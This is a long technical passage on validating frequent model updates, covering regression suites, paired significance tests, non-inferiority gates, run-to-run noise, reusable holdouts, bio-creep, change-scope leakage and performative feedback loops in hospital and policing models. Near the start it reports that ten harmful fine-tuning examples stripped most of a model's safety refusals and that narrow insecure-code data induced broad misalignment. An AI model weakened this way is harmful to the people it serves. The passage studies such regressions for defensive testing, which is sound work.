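A company that updates its model every few hours can't repeat every test each time, and it may argue that a small update needs only a small test. Some evidence supports this. Qi and colleagues found that larger training steps generally reduced safety more, and Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment usually grew as a model learned its narrow data better, so an update that barely changes the weights will usually do little harm.

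It is hard to know in advance which updates will have small effects. The number of examples is a poor guide. Qi and colleagues raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful replies from 1.8 to 88.8 percent with only ten openly harmful examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents. In GPT-4o, about 120 examples of secure code removed nearly all the misalignment that 6,000 examples of insecure code had caused. The subject of the data is also a poor guide. Mathematics problems weakened refusals ten times as much as film reviews did, which few people would have expected.

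Small changes also add up, so the comparison with an older, fixed version that exposes a patient attacker is needed for honest updates too.

A better argument is that testers should focus on where regressions are likely. Operators can measure an update's effects outside its intended scope after training, but to choose a small test they need some way to predict where those effects will occur.

### Predicting where regressions fall

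Sheng and Lu tested whether any signal could identify negative flips, the items that an update would break. They studied five updates within families of open models, such as Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, on six tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. Some signals measured one version's confidence in its answer, and others measured how far the two versions differed on the same item. They rated each signal by the chance that it would rank a randomly chosen negative flip as riskier than a randomly chosen item that stayed correct, so a rating of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

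The old model's low confidence in an answer helps predict whether an update will break it, but only on some tests. It worked fairly well on a large multiple-choice test, with ratings between 0.74 and 0.84. On one of the programming tests, the ratings ranged from 0.44 to 0.64, so low confidence was little better than chance and sometimes misleading. Comparing the old and new versions helped more often on code and harder mathematics, but the best signal changed from one update to another. Combining several signals rarely beat the best single one.

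Those ratings cover only items that the old model answered correctly, and an operator seldom knows whether it answered a live request correctly. Without that knowledge, the rating for the new model's confidence, the best signal for multiple choice, fell from 0.82–0.85 to 0.59–0.63 on the large test.

Sheng and Lu also simulated sending the riskiest 10 percent of items back to the old model. For one update, ranking items by the new model's confidence caught 40 percent of the flips on a mathematics test. For another update, the same method caught none of the flips on a programming test, while comparing the two versions caught 29 percent. Of the three cases they highlight, only the comparison clearly raised overall accuracy, by 1.8 points. Sending items back can also introduce errors, because the old model gets some items wrong that the new one gets right. An operator choosing a signal in advance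 would probably do worse, since Sheng and Lu picked theirs after seeing the results and the programming tests contained few flips.

All of this concerns questions already written, and regressions in subjects nobody thought to test are presumably harder to predict. The signals can help testers decide where to add questions, but they aren't reliable enough to justify leaving any out. After an update on refund conversations, the company can reasonably write most of its new test questions about refunds. It still has to repeat a fixed set of questions on everything else the model does, and have people read ordinary replies for habits that no question covers.

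## Verification: comparing the candidate with the current model

A regression suite is a fixed set of questions that every candidate must answer. To verify an update, the operator fixes the suite and the pass marks, then runs the candidate and the current model on the same items. The operator also measures how much the current model's results vary between runs, and checks the results overall and for each important group of cases.

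### The regression suite

Each test item consists of an input and a rule for marking the answer. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) proposes test suites for assistants built into regulated products, such as a help assistant in a system for running clinical trials. Each kind of risk has its own set of tests. "Golden" questions with agreed answers test for factual errors, and other sets cover out-of-scope advice, privacy leaks, bias and adversarial prompts. The framework also lists instability as a separate risk, because a new model version or a changed document can alter an assistant's behaviour even when the host product's code stays the same.

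The company that retrains its customer-service model every month might have a suite of 1,000 items. Half could test the refund rules, and the rest could cover passwords, deliveries, privacy and harmless requests that a model might wrongly refuse. For each comparison, the company has to keep the system prompt, the reference documents, the settings and the marking rules the same. Otherwise it can't tell whether the new weights caused a change in the score.

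### Pairing the answers

Suppose the current model gets 800 of the 1,000 items right and the candidate gets 810. This table pairs the two models' answers item by item.

| | Candidate right | Candidate wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Current model right** | 760 | 40 |
| **Current model wrong** | 50 | 150 |

Accuracy has risen by one point, but 4 percent of all items are negative flips. Sheng and Lu count negative flips as a share of the items the current model got right, which gives 5 percent.

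McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, uses only the 90 items on which one model was right and the other wrong. If the two models were equally good, each of those items would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like a coin toss. A split at least as uneven as 50 to 40 would then occur about 34 percent of the time, so this result doesn't show an improvement. The standard error of the change is roughly

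√(gains + losses) / items = √90 / 1,000,

or 0.95 percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval therefore runs from a loss of about 0.9 points to a gain of about 2.9.

Pairing makes the comparison more precise because a question that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other. If the company had tested each model on a separate set of 1,000 questions, the standard error would have been about 1.8 points, and the company would have needed 3.5 times as many questions for the same precision. Even with pairing, it would need about 7,000 questions for an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one-point gain at this rate of flips.

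Some requirements allow almost no failures, such as never revealing one customer's details to another. Suppose the candidate passes all 300 privacy tests. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of 300 passes would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 1 percent. The company can therefore be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 1 percent. If the tests resemble ordinary chats and the company handles 10,000 chats a day, a failure rate near 1 percent would still mean about 100 leaks a day. The company would need about 30,000 tests without a failure to lower the bound to one in 10,000.

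The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. Thirty rewordings of each of ten questions make 300 trials, but a model that answers one rewording correctly will probably answer the others correctly too, so the true bound is much weaker.

### Run-to-run noise

Some answers change even when the model has not been updated. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random. Even with that randomness switched off, a model can answer the same question differently on different runs, because servers process requests in batches and the make-up of a batch slightly affects how numbers are rounded inside the model.

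An operator can measure this noise by running the current model twice and counting the answers that change. *Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) reports this test on two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Changing the batches altered just under 1 percent of their multiple-choice answers, nearly always where the model had been almost undecided. When the models solved mathematics problems step by step, 4.0 to 6.8 percent of their final answers changed.

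On 1,000 such problems, 40 to 68 answers would change without any update. Some would change from one wrong answer to another, but noise of that size could still explain a good part of the 90 flips in the example. The company can reduce the noise by running every item several times on each model and comparing the average scores, though this multiplies the cost of the test. For privacy tests, however, it should count a single leak in any run as a failure.

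### Groups of cases and pass marks

A model can get much worse on a small group of items even as its overall score improves. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 items concern the accounts of customers who have died, and 12 of the 40 losses and 2 of the 50 gains fall in that group. Accuracy for the group drops by 20 points while overall accuracy rises by one. Chance alone would produce a split this uneven about 1.3 percent of the time, so the company would have good reason to hold back the update. But if it searched 20 similar groups for the worst result, it would find at least one split like this by chance nearly a quarter of the time. It should therefore choose the groups before it sees any results.

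It should also choose the pass marks in advance, and say what a candidate has to prove. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, compare two rules that look alike. Let D be the measured change in a group's score, s its standard error, and ε the largest fall the operator will tolerate. One rule releases the candidate unless the test detects harm:

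D + 1.64s ≥ −ε.

The other, a non-inferiority test, releases it only if the test rules out an unacceptable fall:

D − 1.64s ≥ −ε.

Under the first rule, a smaller and noisier test makes release easier. Suppose a candidate has a true loss of 20 points, the operator tolerates a loss of 5, and the standard error is 10. The first rule releases this candidate 56 percent of the time, while the second rule releases it less than 0.1 percent of the time.

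The researchers also simulated an update with 32 groups and 512 paired results in each. One group had fallen by 0.022, just over the tolerance of 0.02, and the others had improved. The first rule, with the usual correction for testing many groups, released the candidate in 99.7 percent of trials, compared with 2.6 percent for the non-inferiority test. The correction makes false alarms rarer, but here it also made harm harder to detect. These releases would have done little damage because the fall was so small, but the 20-point example shows that the same rule can let through much larger losses.

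The non-inferiority test needs no correction for the number of groups if the candidate has to pass in all of them. A harmful candidate is accepted only if it passes by mistake in the group it harms, and the test limits that chance to 5 percent however many other groups there are. However, requiring a pass in every group makes a good candidate more likely to be rejected. If it has a 95 percent chance of passing in each of 32 independent groups, it passes in all of them only 19 percent of the time.

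In the company's example, the lower limit for the overall change is 1 − 1.64 × 0.95, or about −0.56 points. With a tolerance of one point, the candidate passes. The company has good evidence that the candidate is less than one point worse than the current model, though it hasn't shown that the candidate is better. With a tolerance of half a point, the same candidate fails, so someone keen to release it would be tempted to pick the larger tolerance after seeing the result.

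Small groups are the main practical obstacle. Zhang, Wu and Qian trained small networks to read handwritten digits and treated each digit as a group, with 35 to 37 test cases per digit and a tolerance of three points. Their gate rejected every candidate, even in a second set of runs where further training had raised average accuracy. They used a very general test that would need about 6,700 cases per digit to pass a candidate with no measured change. A test that uses the low rate of flips would need about 270 cases per group at the rate in the company's example, but its approximation is less reliable for small samples.

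If a candidate fails, the procedure keeps the current model and ends the attempt. Testing a repaired candidate requires either new test data or a plan for repeated testing that the operator set in advance.

### Many candidates, one gate

If a gate wrongly passes 5 percent of harmful candidates, the chance that it passes at least one of 100 independent harmful candidates is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4 percent. A developer who trains 100 variants and releases any that passes is therefore likely to release one that got through by luck. When Zhang, Wu and Qian simulated this with 100 harmful candidates, at least one passed in 97.5 percent of trials. Dividing the 5 percent error rate by the number of candidates brought this down to 3.0 percent, but a test this strict also needs more data to pass a good candidate. A less demanding solution is to pick the best variant using separate development data, then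 put only that one through the gate.

The same problem arises when updates follow one another. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) divides a single error budget among an unlimited series of updates, giving the kth update a share proportional to 1/k². If the whole budget is 5 percent, the first update gets about 3 percent, the tenth 0.03 percent and the hundredth 0.0003 percent. The number of marked answers needed rises slowly, and the hundredth test requires roughly three times as many as the first.

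### Learning the test

Dividing the error rate works if the candidates don't depend on earlier results from the same test items, but they often do. An engineer who sees the candidate fail a question about lost parcels may add training examples about lost parcels, and the next score on that question will be a weaker measure of how well the model handles parcel questions in general.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how misleading a reused test set can become. They generated 20,000 cases with 10,000 random attributes each and gave every case one of two labels at random, so no classifier could be right more than half the time on average on new data. They split the cases evenly into a training set and a test set, looked for attributes that seemed to predict the label in both, and combined 500 of them into a classifier.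 It was over 63 percent accurate on the test set but only 50 percent accurate on new data.

Their remedy, the reusable holdout, puts a program between the developer and the test items. The developer submits a model, and the program compares the model's scores on the training and test data. If the scores are within a set threshold of each other, the program returns only the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the test items. Otherwise, it returns the test score with random noise added and deducts one from a budget. When the budget runs out, the operator has to collect new test items.

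In the coin-toss experiment this prevented the false result, but the scores it returned could be off by up to four points, which is too imprecise for an operator who wants to enforce a one-point tolerance. In theory the program can answer a very large number of queries, as long as the number of overfitted ones grows no faster than the square of the test set's size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) also notes this limit. But the constants in the proof, taken literally, would require more than eight million test items to guarantee four-point accuracy over 100 queries. Dwork and colleagues say they did not intend those values for direct use.

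Most operators would do better to keep two test suites. Engineers can study every failure in the first. They can't see the items in the second, which gets new items regularly, and they learn only whether a finished candidate passed or failed it. Even that result reveals a little about the hidden items, so the second suite also becomes less reliable with use, but much more slowly than the first.

### Slow decline

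Suppose an operator lets each update lose up to one point compared with the version before it, and every update loses the full point.

| Update | Accuracy | Loss since the previous version | Loss since the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | – | – |
| 1 | 89% | 1 point | 1 point |
| 5 | 85% | 1 point | 5 points |
| 10 | 80% | 1 point | 10 points |
| 20 | 70% | 1 point | 20 points |

All 20 updates meet the rule. Medical statisticians call this bio-creep, a term from trials that compare each new drug with the last one found to be not much worse. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated it with diagnostic software whose sensitivity (the share of ill patients it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears) both started at about 0.79. Each candidate was 2.5 points worse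 on one measure, within the tolerance of five points, and 1.25 points better on the other. The measure that declined alternated from one candidate to the next.

When the policy compared each candidate only with the latest approved version, it approved about nine updates, and both measures fell to about 0.72. When it compared each candidate with every version approved so far, it approved about one update, and both measures stayed near 0.78. Comparing only with the original worked in that simulation but did badly in another, where the candidates first improved and then alternately got worse and better. There, the model lost some of its earlier gains and finished at 0.75, compared with 0.80 when candidates were checked against all approved versions.

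In a simulation where every candidate was a large improvement, the stricter policy approved candidates more slowly, and average sensitivity over the period was 0.75 instead of 0.77. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) adds that this kind of error control works only if the data come from the same source, with the same patterns, throughout. An operator whose users change over time should therefore run the old and new versions side by side on current questions, instead of comparing today's score with last year's.

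A model can decline slowly even if every verdict is correct, because each approved update can lose up to the tolerance. Twenty such updates with a one-point tolerance could produce the decline in the table. Balachandran presents the shared error budget as a protection against bio-creep, but it limits only the chance of ever approving an update that breaks its tolerance, so the operator also has to limit the total loss. If 20 updates share a total allowance of five points, each can lose a quarter of a point on average. Tests that precise need 16 times as many items as tests with a one-point tolerance, or about 39,000 instead of 2,400 at the flip rate in the company's example. Comparing every candidate with the original as well, and allowing five points for that comparison, takes far fewer items.

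### Test items in the training data

User feedback logs can also contain test questions. Staff may run the test suite through the live product, users may paste in questions from a public test, or the company may write its test questions from the same conversations it later trains on. A candidate trained on these logs can then score well by memorizing the answers.

To keep test items out of the training data, the company can set aside a random share of user accounts before each round of training and use their conversations only for testing. Splitting by account is safer than splitting by message, because one customer may ask the same question several times. The company should also label its own test traffic so that the training program skips it, and search each training batch for close copies of test items. It can also write some new items for every update. If the candidate does much better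 on old items than on new ones of similar difficulty, the old ones were probably in its training data.

Complaints are a poor way to choose test cases for the comparison. While a candidate runs in the background, users see only the current model's replies, so their complaints mostly point to the current model's mistakes. Comparing the two models on those cases will make the candidate look better than it is. Balachandran requires the operator to decide which cases to mark before anyone knows how they turned out. Complaints can still supply questions for the regression suite, which checks that known faults are gone.

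### Marking only the disagreements

Marking answers by hand is often the most expensive part of a test. Balachandran's method, DISCERN, saves labour by running both models on live requests and comparing their outputs. When both give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so the request doesn't affect the difference in their accuracy. If the models disagree on a share ρ of requests, their accuracy differs by at most ρ.

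Suppose the tolerance is one percentage point and the two models disagree on 0.4 percent of requests. Once the operator has seen enough requests to be confident that the true disagreement rate is below 1 percent, it can approve the update without marking any answers. If the models disagree more often, people mark a random sample of the disagreements.

In tests with a one-point tolerance, DISCERN approved 56 percent of harmless updates without any marked answers. Harmless updates with too many disagreements to be approved this way needed a median of 327 marked answers, compared with 2,906 when the same statistical test used requests chosen without regard to disagreement. DISCERN detected 98.6 percent of the updates that lost at least two points and flagged no harmless ones. Most of the updates were to simple classifiers, and the language models had at most 1.4 billion weights and only sorted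 text into categories. The guarantee doesn't cover open-ended replies that a judge has to score.

DISCERN also lets the operator check the results continuously and stop as soon as they are clear. Ordinary tests don't allow this, because someone who keeps checking will eventually see a good result by chance. Usama and Qadir simulated updates that were exactly at the limit of what the operator would accept. An ordinary 95 percent bound, recalculated after every five requests, wrongly approved 33 percent of the updates. A bound designed for continuous checking approved 0.05 percent.

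### Declaring the scope of an update

An update meant to change many answers will always produce disagreements between the candidate and the current model, so Usama and Qadir ask where the changes occurred. Before training, the developer declares which inputs the update is supposed to affect, called the declared change envelope, and publishes a hash of the declaration. The developer then cannot alter the declaration to fit the results without detection. This approach suits regulators who accept certain changes in advance, since they need evidence that an update stayed within the plan.

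Leakage is the share of inputs outside the envelope on which the model's decision changed:

leakage = P(decision changed | input outside the declared scope).

Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 requests concern refunds, and an update meant only for refunds changes the decision on 250 of them and on 900 of the other requests. Leakage, the share of requests outside the declared scope whose decisions changed, is 900/9,000, or 10 percent. Only 250 of the 1,150 changes, or 22 percent, fell within the scope. The operator can calculate both figures without knowing the correct answers, because the calculation only compares the two models' decisions.

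To test whether leakage is below a limit ε, the operator picks a lower rate q that it hopes the update achieves and starts a running score at 1. It multiplies the score by (1 − q)/(1 − ε) for each unchanged decision outside the scope and by q/ε for each changed one. If the true leakage is ε or more, the score has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20, however often the operator checks it, so the operator can approve the update as soon as the score reaches 20.

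With ε at 2 percent and q at 1 percent, the candidate passes after 296 unchanged decisions in a row. Each changed decision halves the score, which takes about 68 more unchanged decisions to offset. Usama and Qadir average the score over several values of q, so an update with no leakage passes after 172 inputs. No valid test could pass such an update with fewer than about 149. The inputs must be a random sample of the traffic and must not have been used to train or choose the candidate.

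### How far updates spread

The researchers trained narrow updates on several open models and measured their effects on about 12,000 multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven subject areas. One update taught medicine from 2,000 exam questions, another law from 2,000 legal questions, and a third, the policy update, taught the model to classify science and technology news as business. The researchers mostly used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model.

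Across these updates, only about 7 to 36 percent of the changed decisions fell within the declared scope. The table shows results from one training run per update. The second-to-last column shows leakage after a remedy called anchoring, and the last column shows the intended change without and with anchoring. The intended change is the gain in accuracy for the medicine and law updates, and the increase in the share of science and technology articles filed under business for the policy update.

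| Model and update | Changes within scope | Leakage | Leakage with anchoring | Intended change, without → with anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, medicine | 33.5% | 9.9% | 3.3% | 2.2 → 2.2 points |
| Qwen, law | 24.0% | 9.5% | 2.2% | 8.1 → 6.9 points |
| Qwen, policy | 9.7% | 21.8% | 1.6% | 82.7 → 84.3 points |
| Llama, medicine | 25.2% | 15.9% | 5.2% | 1.3 → 2.5 points |
| Llama, law | 22.3% | 15.6% | 3.1% | 8.8 → 11.7 points |
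| Llama, policy | 7.6% | 30.5% | 2.7% | 83.1 → 83.9 points |

An accuracy test would have missed much of this. Qwen's medical update raised accuracy outside medicine by 1.1 points, but 7.7 percent of the answers there had switched between right and wrong. The policy update did lower accuracy, because the training questions always listed the options in the same order. The model partly learned to choose the letter that stood for business, whatever the question. Shuffling the options cut Qwen's leakage from 21.8 to 7.9 percent and eliminated the loss of accuracy.

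Across 256 trained versions, leakage closely followed the KL divergence between the two models' answers outside the scope. KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. If the current model's top answer is more probable than the runner-up by a gap of g, an update can change the decision only if the divergence on that input is at least g²/2. For a gap of 0.1, the divergence must be at least 0.005, and for a gap of 0.6, at least 0.18.

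The usual remedies didn't control this divergence well. Smaller training steps, a scaled-down update, and mixing in examples of the current model's behaviour each either left too much leakage or removed much of the intended change. Holding the candidate close to the current model on the training questions limited leakage at full strength, but it also shrank the policy change from about 83 points to almost nothing.

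Anchoring holds the candidate close to the current model on ordinary requests instead. Training minimises

error on the new task + β × KL divergence from the current model on sample requests,

where β sets the strength of the anchor. The sample requests need no correct answers. This resembles the replay method that preserved safety in the experiments by Alssum and colleagues, except that it protects whatever the current model does, good or bad. It therefore also suppresses useful side effects.

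None of the plain LoRA updates could pass a test for 5 percent leakage. With anchoring at a suitable strength, all six in the table passed after 200 to 1,750 inputs. They passed again with new training runs and held-out questions. The sample requests had to match the format of the traffic they were meant to protect, but their subjects mattered less. On a larger set of medical questions, anchoring reduced Qwen's gain from 2.8 points to between 1.5 and 2.2. A third model, Mistral-7B, failed the 5 percent test in most attempts even with anchoring.

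An update can have low average leakage and still change almost every answer in one group. One anchored update that planted 400 false facts in Qwen had only 5.3 percent leakage overall but changed about 90 percent of the answers about closely related facts. Operators should therefore declare such groups and test them separately, as with accuracy.

Leakage also adds up over a series of updates. After four plain updates, 19 percent of Qwen's decisions and 41 percent of Llama's had changed outside all the declared scopes. With anchoring, the figures were 4.3 and 5.8 percent. The guaranteed limit for a series is the sum of the limits for each update, so at 5 percent per update it reaches 100 percent after 20 updates and no longer restricts leakage.

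### Choosing between the methods

DISCERN, the group-by-group test and the leakage test appeared within months of one another and answer different questions.

| Method | What a pass means | Correct answers needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DISCERN | Accuracy has not fallen by more than the tolerance | None, or a sample of the disagreements | Can miss where answers changed if gains and losses cancel |
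| Group-by-group non-inferiority | No named group has fallen by more than its tolerance | For every test case | Needs many cases in every group |
| Declared change envelope | Few decisions changed outside the declared scope | None | Doesn't show whether any change was good or bad |

Usama and Qadir write that DISCERN can approve only updates with little disagreement overall, but this is true only of the version that needs no marked answers. With marked answers, DISCERN also approved harmless updates that changed up to a fifth of decisions. Their stronger objection is that DISCERN measures accuracy, so an update that loses many right answers can pass if it gains as many new ones.

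The refund company could sensibly combine these three methods. It could use the leakage test on requests unrelated to refunds, where it wants nothing to change. For refund requests, where it expects changes, people could mark a sample of the answers on which the two models disagree. The non-inferiority test could cover the few groups it most wants to protect, with enough items in each to make a pass possible.

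### Open-ended replies

The leakage test did not work for ordinary chat. Usama and Qadir gave 2,000 open-ended prompts to each model, and a larger model judged whether the substance of each reply had changed. Running the current model again in different batches was enough to change 21.4 percent of Qwen's replies and 11.4 percent of Llama's, because one different word early in a long reply can change the rest of it.

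Plain updates changed 40 to 51 percent of the replies. Anchored updates changed 23 to 25 percent for Qwen and 28 to 36 percent for Llama, so anchoring removed much of the extra change. But no version could pass a test with a leakage limit of 5 or even 10 percent, and neither could the current model when compared with itself. The researchers didn't check the judge's verdicts against human ones, so some of the changes it counted may have been harmless.

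Servers whose results don't depend on the batch would remove part of this noise. Another option is to test only the decisions in a reply. The refund company could have a program extract whether each reply grants the refund, which deadline it gives and whether it passes the customer to a person, then compare these decisions between the models. People would still need to judge tone, flattery and anything else the program doesn't extract.

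## Validation when the model has shaped its own evidence

The comparisons so far assume that the correct answers stay the same whichever model is in use. That assumption fails when people act on a model's predictions, because their actions can change the outcomes that testers later use to score the model.

Suppose a hospital uses a model to warn staff about patients who are likely to deteriorate. Of the hospital's 10,000 patients a year, 1,000 have a warning sign, such as a certain combination of blood results. Without early treatment, 40 percent of these patients deteriorate, compared with 5 percent of the others. The model has learned these figures from old records and issues a warning whenever the risk is above 20 percent. Staff treat all 1,000 patients with the sign early, which prevents 90 percent of the deteriorations among them. The hospital then retrains the model on that year's records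 alone.

| | 1,000 patients with the sign | 9,000 patients without it |
|---|---|---|
| Would deteriorate without a warning | 400 (40%) | 450 (5%) |
| Deteriorated in that year's records | 40 (4%) | 450 (5%) |
| Risk according to the current model | 40% | 5% |
| Risk according to the candidate | 4% | 5% |

The candidate has learned to treat the warning sign as harmless, so it issues no warnings. The hospital validates it by comparing it with the current model on held-out records from the same year. The current model does badly because 96 percent of its warnings look like false alarms. For patients with the sign, its average squared error is 0.168, compared with 0.038 for the candidate. The hospital therefore releases the candidate, and the next year 400 patients with the sign deteriorate, up from 40. The candidate's error for these patients is now 0.370, nearly ten times its test error. Retraining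 on the new records would bring the warnings back.

Nobody tampered with the records, and having more of them would only make the hospital more confident in the wrong answer. Running the candidate model silently alongside the current one wouldn't help either, because staff would still be acting on the current model's warnings.

### What repeated retraining settles on

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. The influence can make that outcome less or more likely. The hospital's warnings prevent what they predict, but a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

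Let θ stand for a model's weights and D(θ) for the distribution of data that arises while that model is in use. The model's performative risk is

PR(θ) = average loss of θ on data from D(θ),

where the loss is a measure of error. A test on existing records measures the candidate's average loss on data from D(current model) instead. For the hospital's patients with the warning sign, that was the difference between 0.370 and 0.038.

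A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it gives rise to returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε × β / γ < 1,

where ε limits how far the data move when the weights change by one unit, β limits how abruptly the slope of the loss can change, and γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its lowest point. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so a value of 0.5 at least halves it.

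Without these conditions, retraining may never settle. The hospital's model swings back and forth because a small drop in predicted risk, from just above 20 percent to just below, stops treatment for 1,000 patients. The proof also doesn't cover the large neural networks behind chatbots, because their loss has many low points.

Even a stable model may not have the lowest error. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a coin whose chance of landing heads depends partly on the forecast. In one version, the forecast is 0.5 + θ and the true chance of heads is 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2θ. Retraining moves θ from 0.2 to 0.24, then to 0.248, and then towards 0.25. At that point the model forecasts a 75 percent chance of heads, which is the true chance. But a model that forecasts 83 percent has a slightly lower squared error, 0.183 instead of 0.188, because its exaggerated forecast makes the coin more predictable.

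The model with the lowest performative risk isn't necessarily the one a hospital wants, because performative risk measures only prediction error. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of a model that predicts a patient's death and so leads doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment. If the patient then dies, the prediction counts as correct.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, takes a more hopeful view of retraining. Hardt assumes that part of each outcome, s, doesn't depend on the model. On a video site, s might be a video's quality, while the site's prediction of how long people will watch also affects how prominently it displays the video. In the simplest case, each round of retraining gives

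next prediction = (s + b × current prediction) / (1 + δ),

where b is the strength of the feedback and δ is a penalty on large predictions. The predictions converge whenever b lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ, so a large enough penalty can tame very strong feedback. If b is the same for every video, the final predictions have the wrong scale but rank the videos by quality.

The value of b may differ between patients, because treatment helps some more than others. Suppose one group has an untreated risk of 40 percent, and staff effort lowers it by half of the predicted risk, so b is −0.5. Another group has a risk of 30 percent that treatment can't change, so b is 0. Without a penalty, retraining settles at 0.40/1.5, or about 27 percent, for the first group and 30 percent for the second. Both predictions match the patients' outcomes, but staff who treat the highest-scoring patients first will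 now start with the group whose risk they can't lower.

Hardt also shows how to recover s, the untreated risk, from three successive versions of a model. For the treatable patients, the predictions would be 40, 20 and 30 percent. The second change is −0.5 times the first, which gives b. Adding 0.5 × 40 to the second prediction, 20, then gives an untreated risk of 40 percent. This method needs no new experiment, but it works only if the feedback follows the formula and nothing else changes between versions.

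### Simulated hospitals and real ones

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care* (2023), simulated the hospital problem with records of 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. They took a chosen share of the deaths that a model had correctly predicted and changed them to survivals in the records, as if staff had acted on the warnings and saved the patients. They then retrained the model on the altered records and set its threshold to catch 90 percent of deaths. After one retraining, the model had lost 9 to 39 percent of its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly identifies.

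In an earlier version of the study, *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), one retraining cut specificity from 0.44 to 0.27 when the warnings saved only 5 percent of the patients whose deaths the model had predicted. Among 1,000 survivors, that raises the number of false alarms from 560 to 730. Retrained models also tended to underestimate risk, as in the worked example. The losses levelled off after two or three rounds of retraining.

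The simulation also changed the outcome to death for 1 percent of the correctly cleared patients, to represent neglect by staff who trusted the model too much. These added deaths may explain part of the loss at the 5 percent setting, although Vaid and colleagues write that retraining did harm even with little or no neglect.

A model can make later ones worse even if it is left unchanged. In the team's simulation, a model that helped staff prevent kidney injury also prevented some of the deaths that would have followed. A new model trained on those records to predict death had a specificity of 0.58 instead of 0.63, even though the kidney model had prevented only 18 of the 1,074 deaths that would otherwise have been in the training data.

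Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated the opposite loop with 31,269 intensive-care stays. They assumed that when a model wrongly predicted death, doctors gave only palliative care and the patient died. The false alarm then entered the records as a correct prediction, and each retraining made the model predict death more readily.

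In this loop, tests on new records make the model look better than it is. Even on clean test data, one common measure, the AUC, did not reveal the damage. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who dies above one who survives. It stayed level while the false alarm rate kept rising, because the model still ranked patients in roughly the same order but separated them at the wrong cutoff.

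In a simulation, Adam and colleagues found that when a model's predictions influenced the data used to retrain it, a model trained on two years of data and never updated did better than one retrained every year. Without this feedback, the model retrained yearly did much better. Retraining on all data, including the original records, slowed the rise in false alarms, as did having doctors sometimes rely on their own judgment. The simulation is a worst case, since few hospitals would base treatment on every false alarm.

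Not retraining a model can also hurt its performance. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested a model on emergency-department records from 2018 to 2023. Retraining it every six months raised its average AUC from 0.875 to 0.893. The study only simulated the model's use on past records, so the model couldn't have influenced them. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review, describes simulations in which retrained sepsis-prediction models maintained their performance better through the disruption of COVID-19 than fixed ones.

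Family doctors in Scotland can already see the third version of SPARRA, a score that predicts emergency hospital admissions. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, which describes the fourth version, warns that doctors may have acted on the older scores and so altered the data used to build the new ones. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* reports that models in German hospitals had an average AUC of 94.2 percent in live use, compared with 94.8 percent on past records. This small difference is reassuring about the models' first release, but the comparison doesn't test what happens when a hospital retrains them on data collected while they were in use.

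### Predictions that decide where people look

A model can also distort its evidence by determining which outcomes people observe. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) studied software that sends police to areas where it predicts crime, then learns from the crimes they find there.

"Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing" models patrol decisions as an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each of two areas. Each day the police draw a ball, visit the area of that colour, and put the ball back. If they find a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. With crime rates of 10 and 11 percent, all patrols eventually go to the area with the higher rate. If the rates are equal, the split of patrols between the areas settles at a level that depends on chance and the starting balls.

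Using estimates of drug crime in two areas of Oakland, the researchers calculated that the area with more drug crime should get 56.7 percent of patrols. In the simulation, its share rose to 100 percent. Adding crimes reported by residents, with equal weight, reduced the error but did not remove it, and their formula then gives that area about 60 percent. This assumes that residents report crime at its true rate wherever the police patrol, which is doubtful.

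Ensign and colleagues propose discarding more of the records from places that police visit more often. Suppose two areas each have a crime rate of 20 percent, and police make 90 visits to one and 10 to the other. They would find 18 crimes in the first and 2 in the second. Keeping 10 percent of the first area's records and 90 percent of the second's leaves an average of 1.8 from each. In the simulations, this led the urn model to divide police visits correctly between the areas. But the method discards most of the data, and it can't correct the record of an area that police never visit.

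Employers learn how well people work only if they hire them, and Cursor's Tab model similarly gets reactions only to the suggestions it shows. If an update makes it stop offering some useful kind of suggestion, users can't accept those suggestions, so later acceptance data can't show that the change was a mistake. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies retraining when operators see outcomes for only some cases and the model also changes the data.

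### Models trained on their own output

A chatbot's output can become training data for its successor, either through the web or because a developer reuses the model's replies. Model collapse is the gradual loss of quality from repeated training on such output. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes it mainly to the progressive loss of information about the real data.

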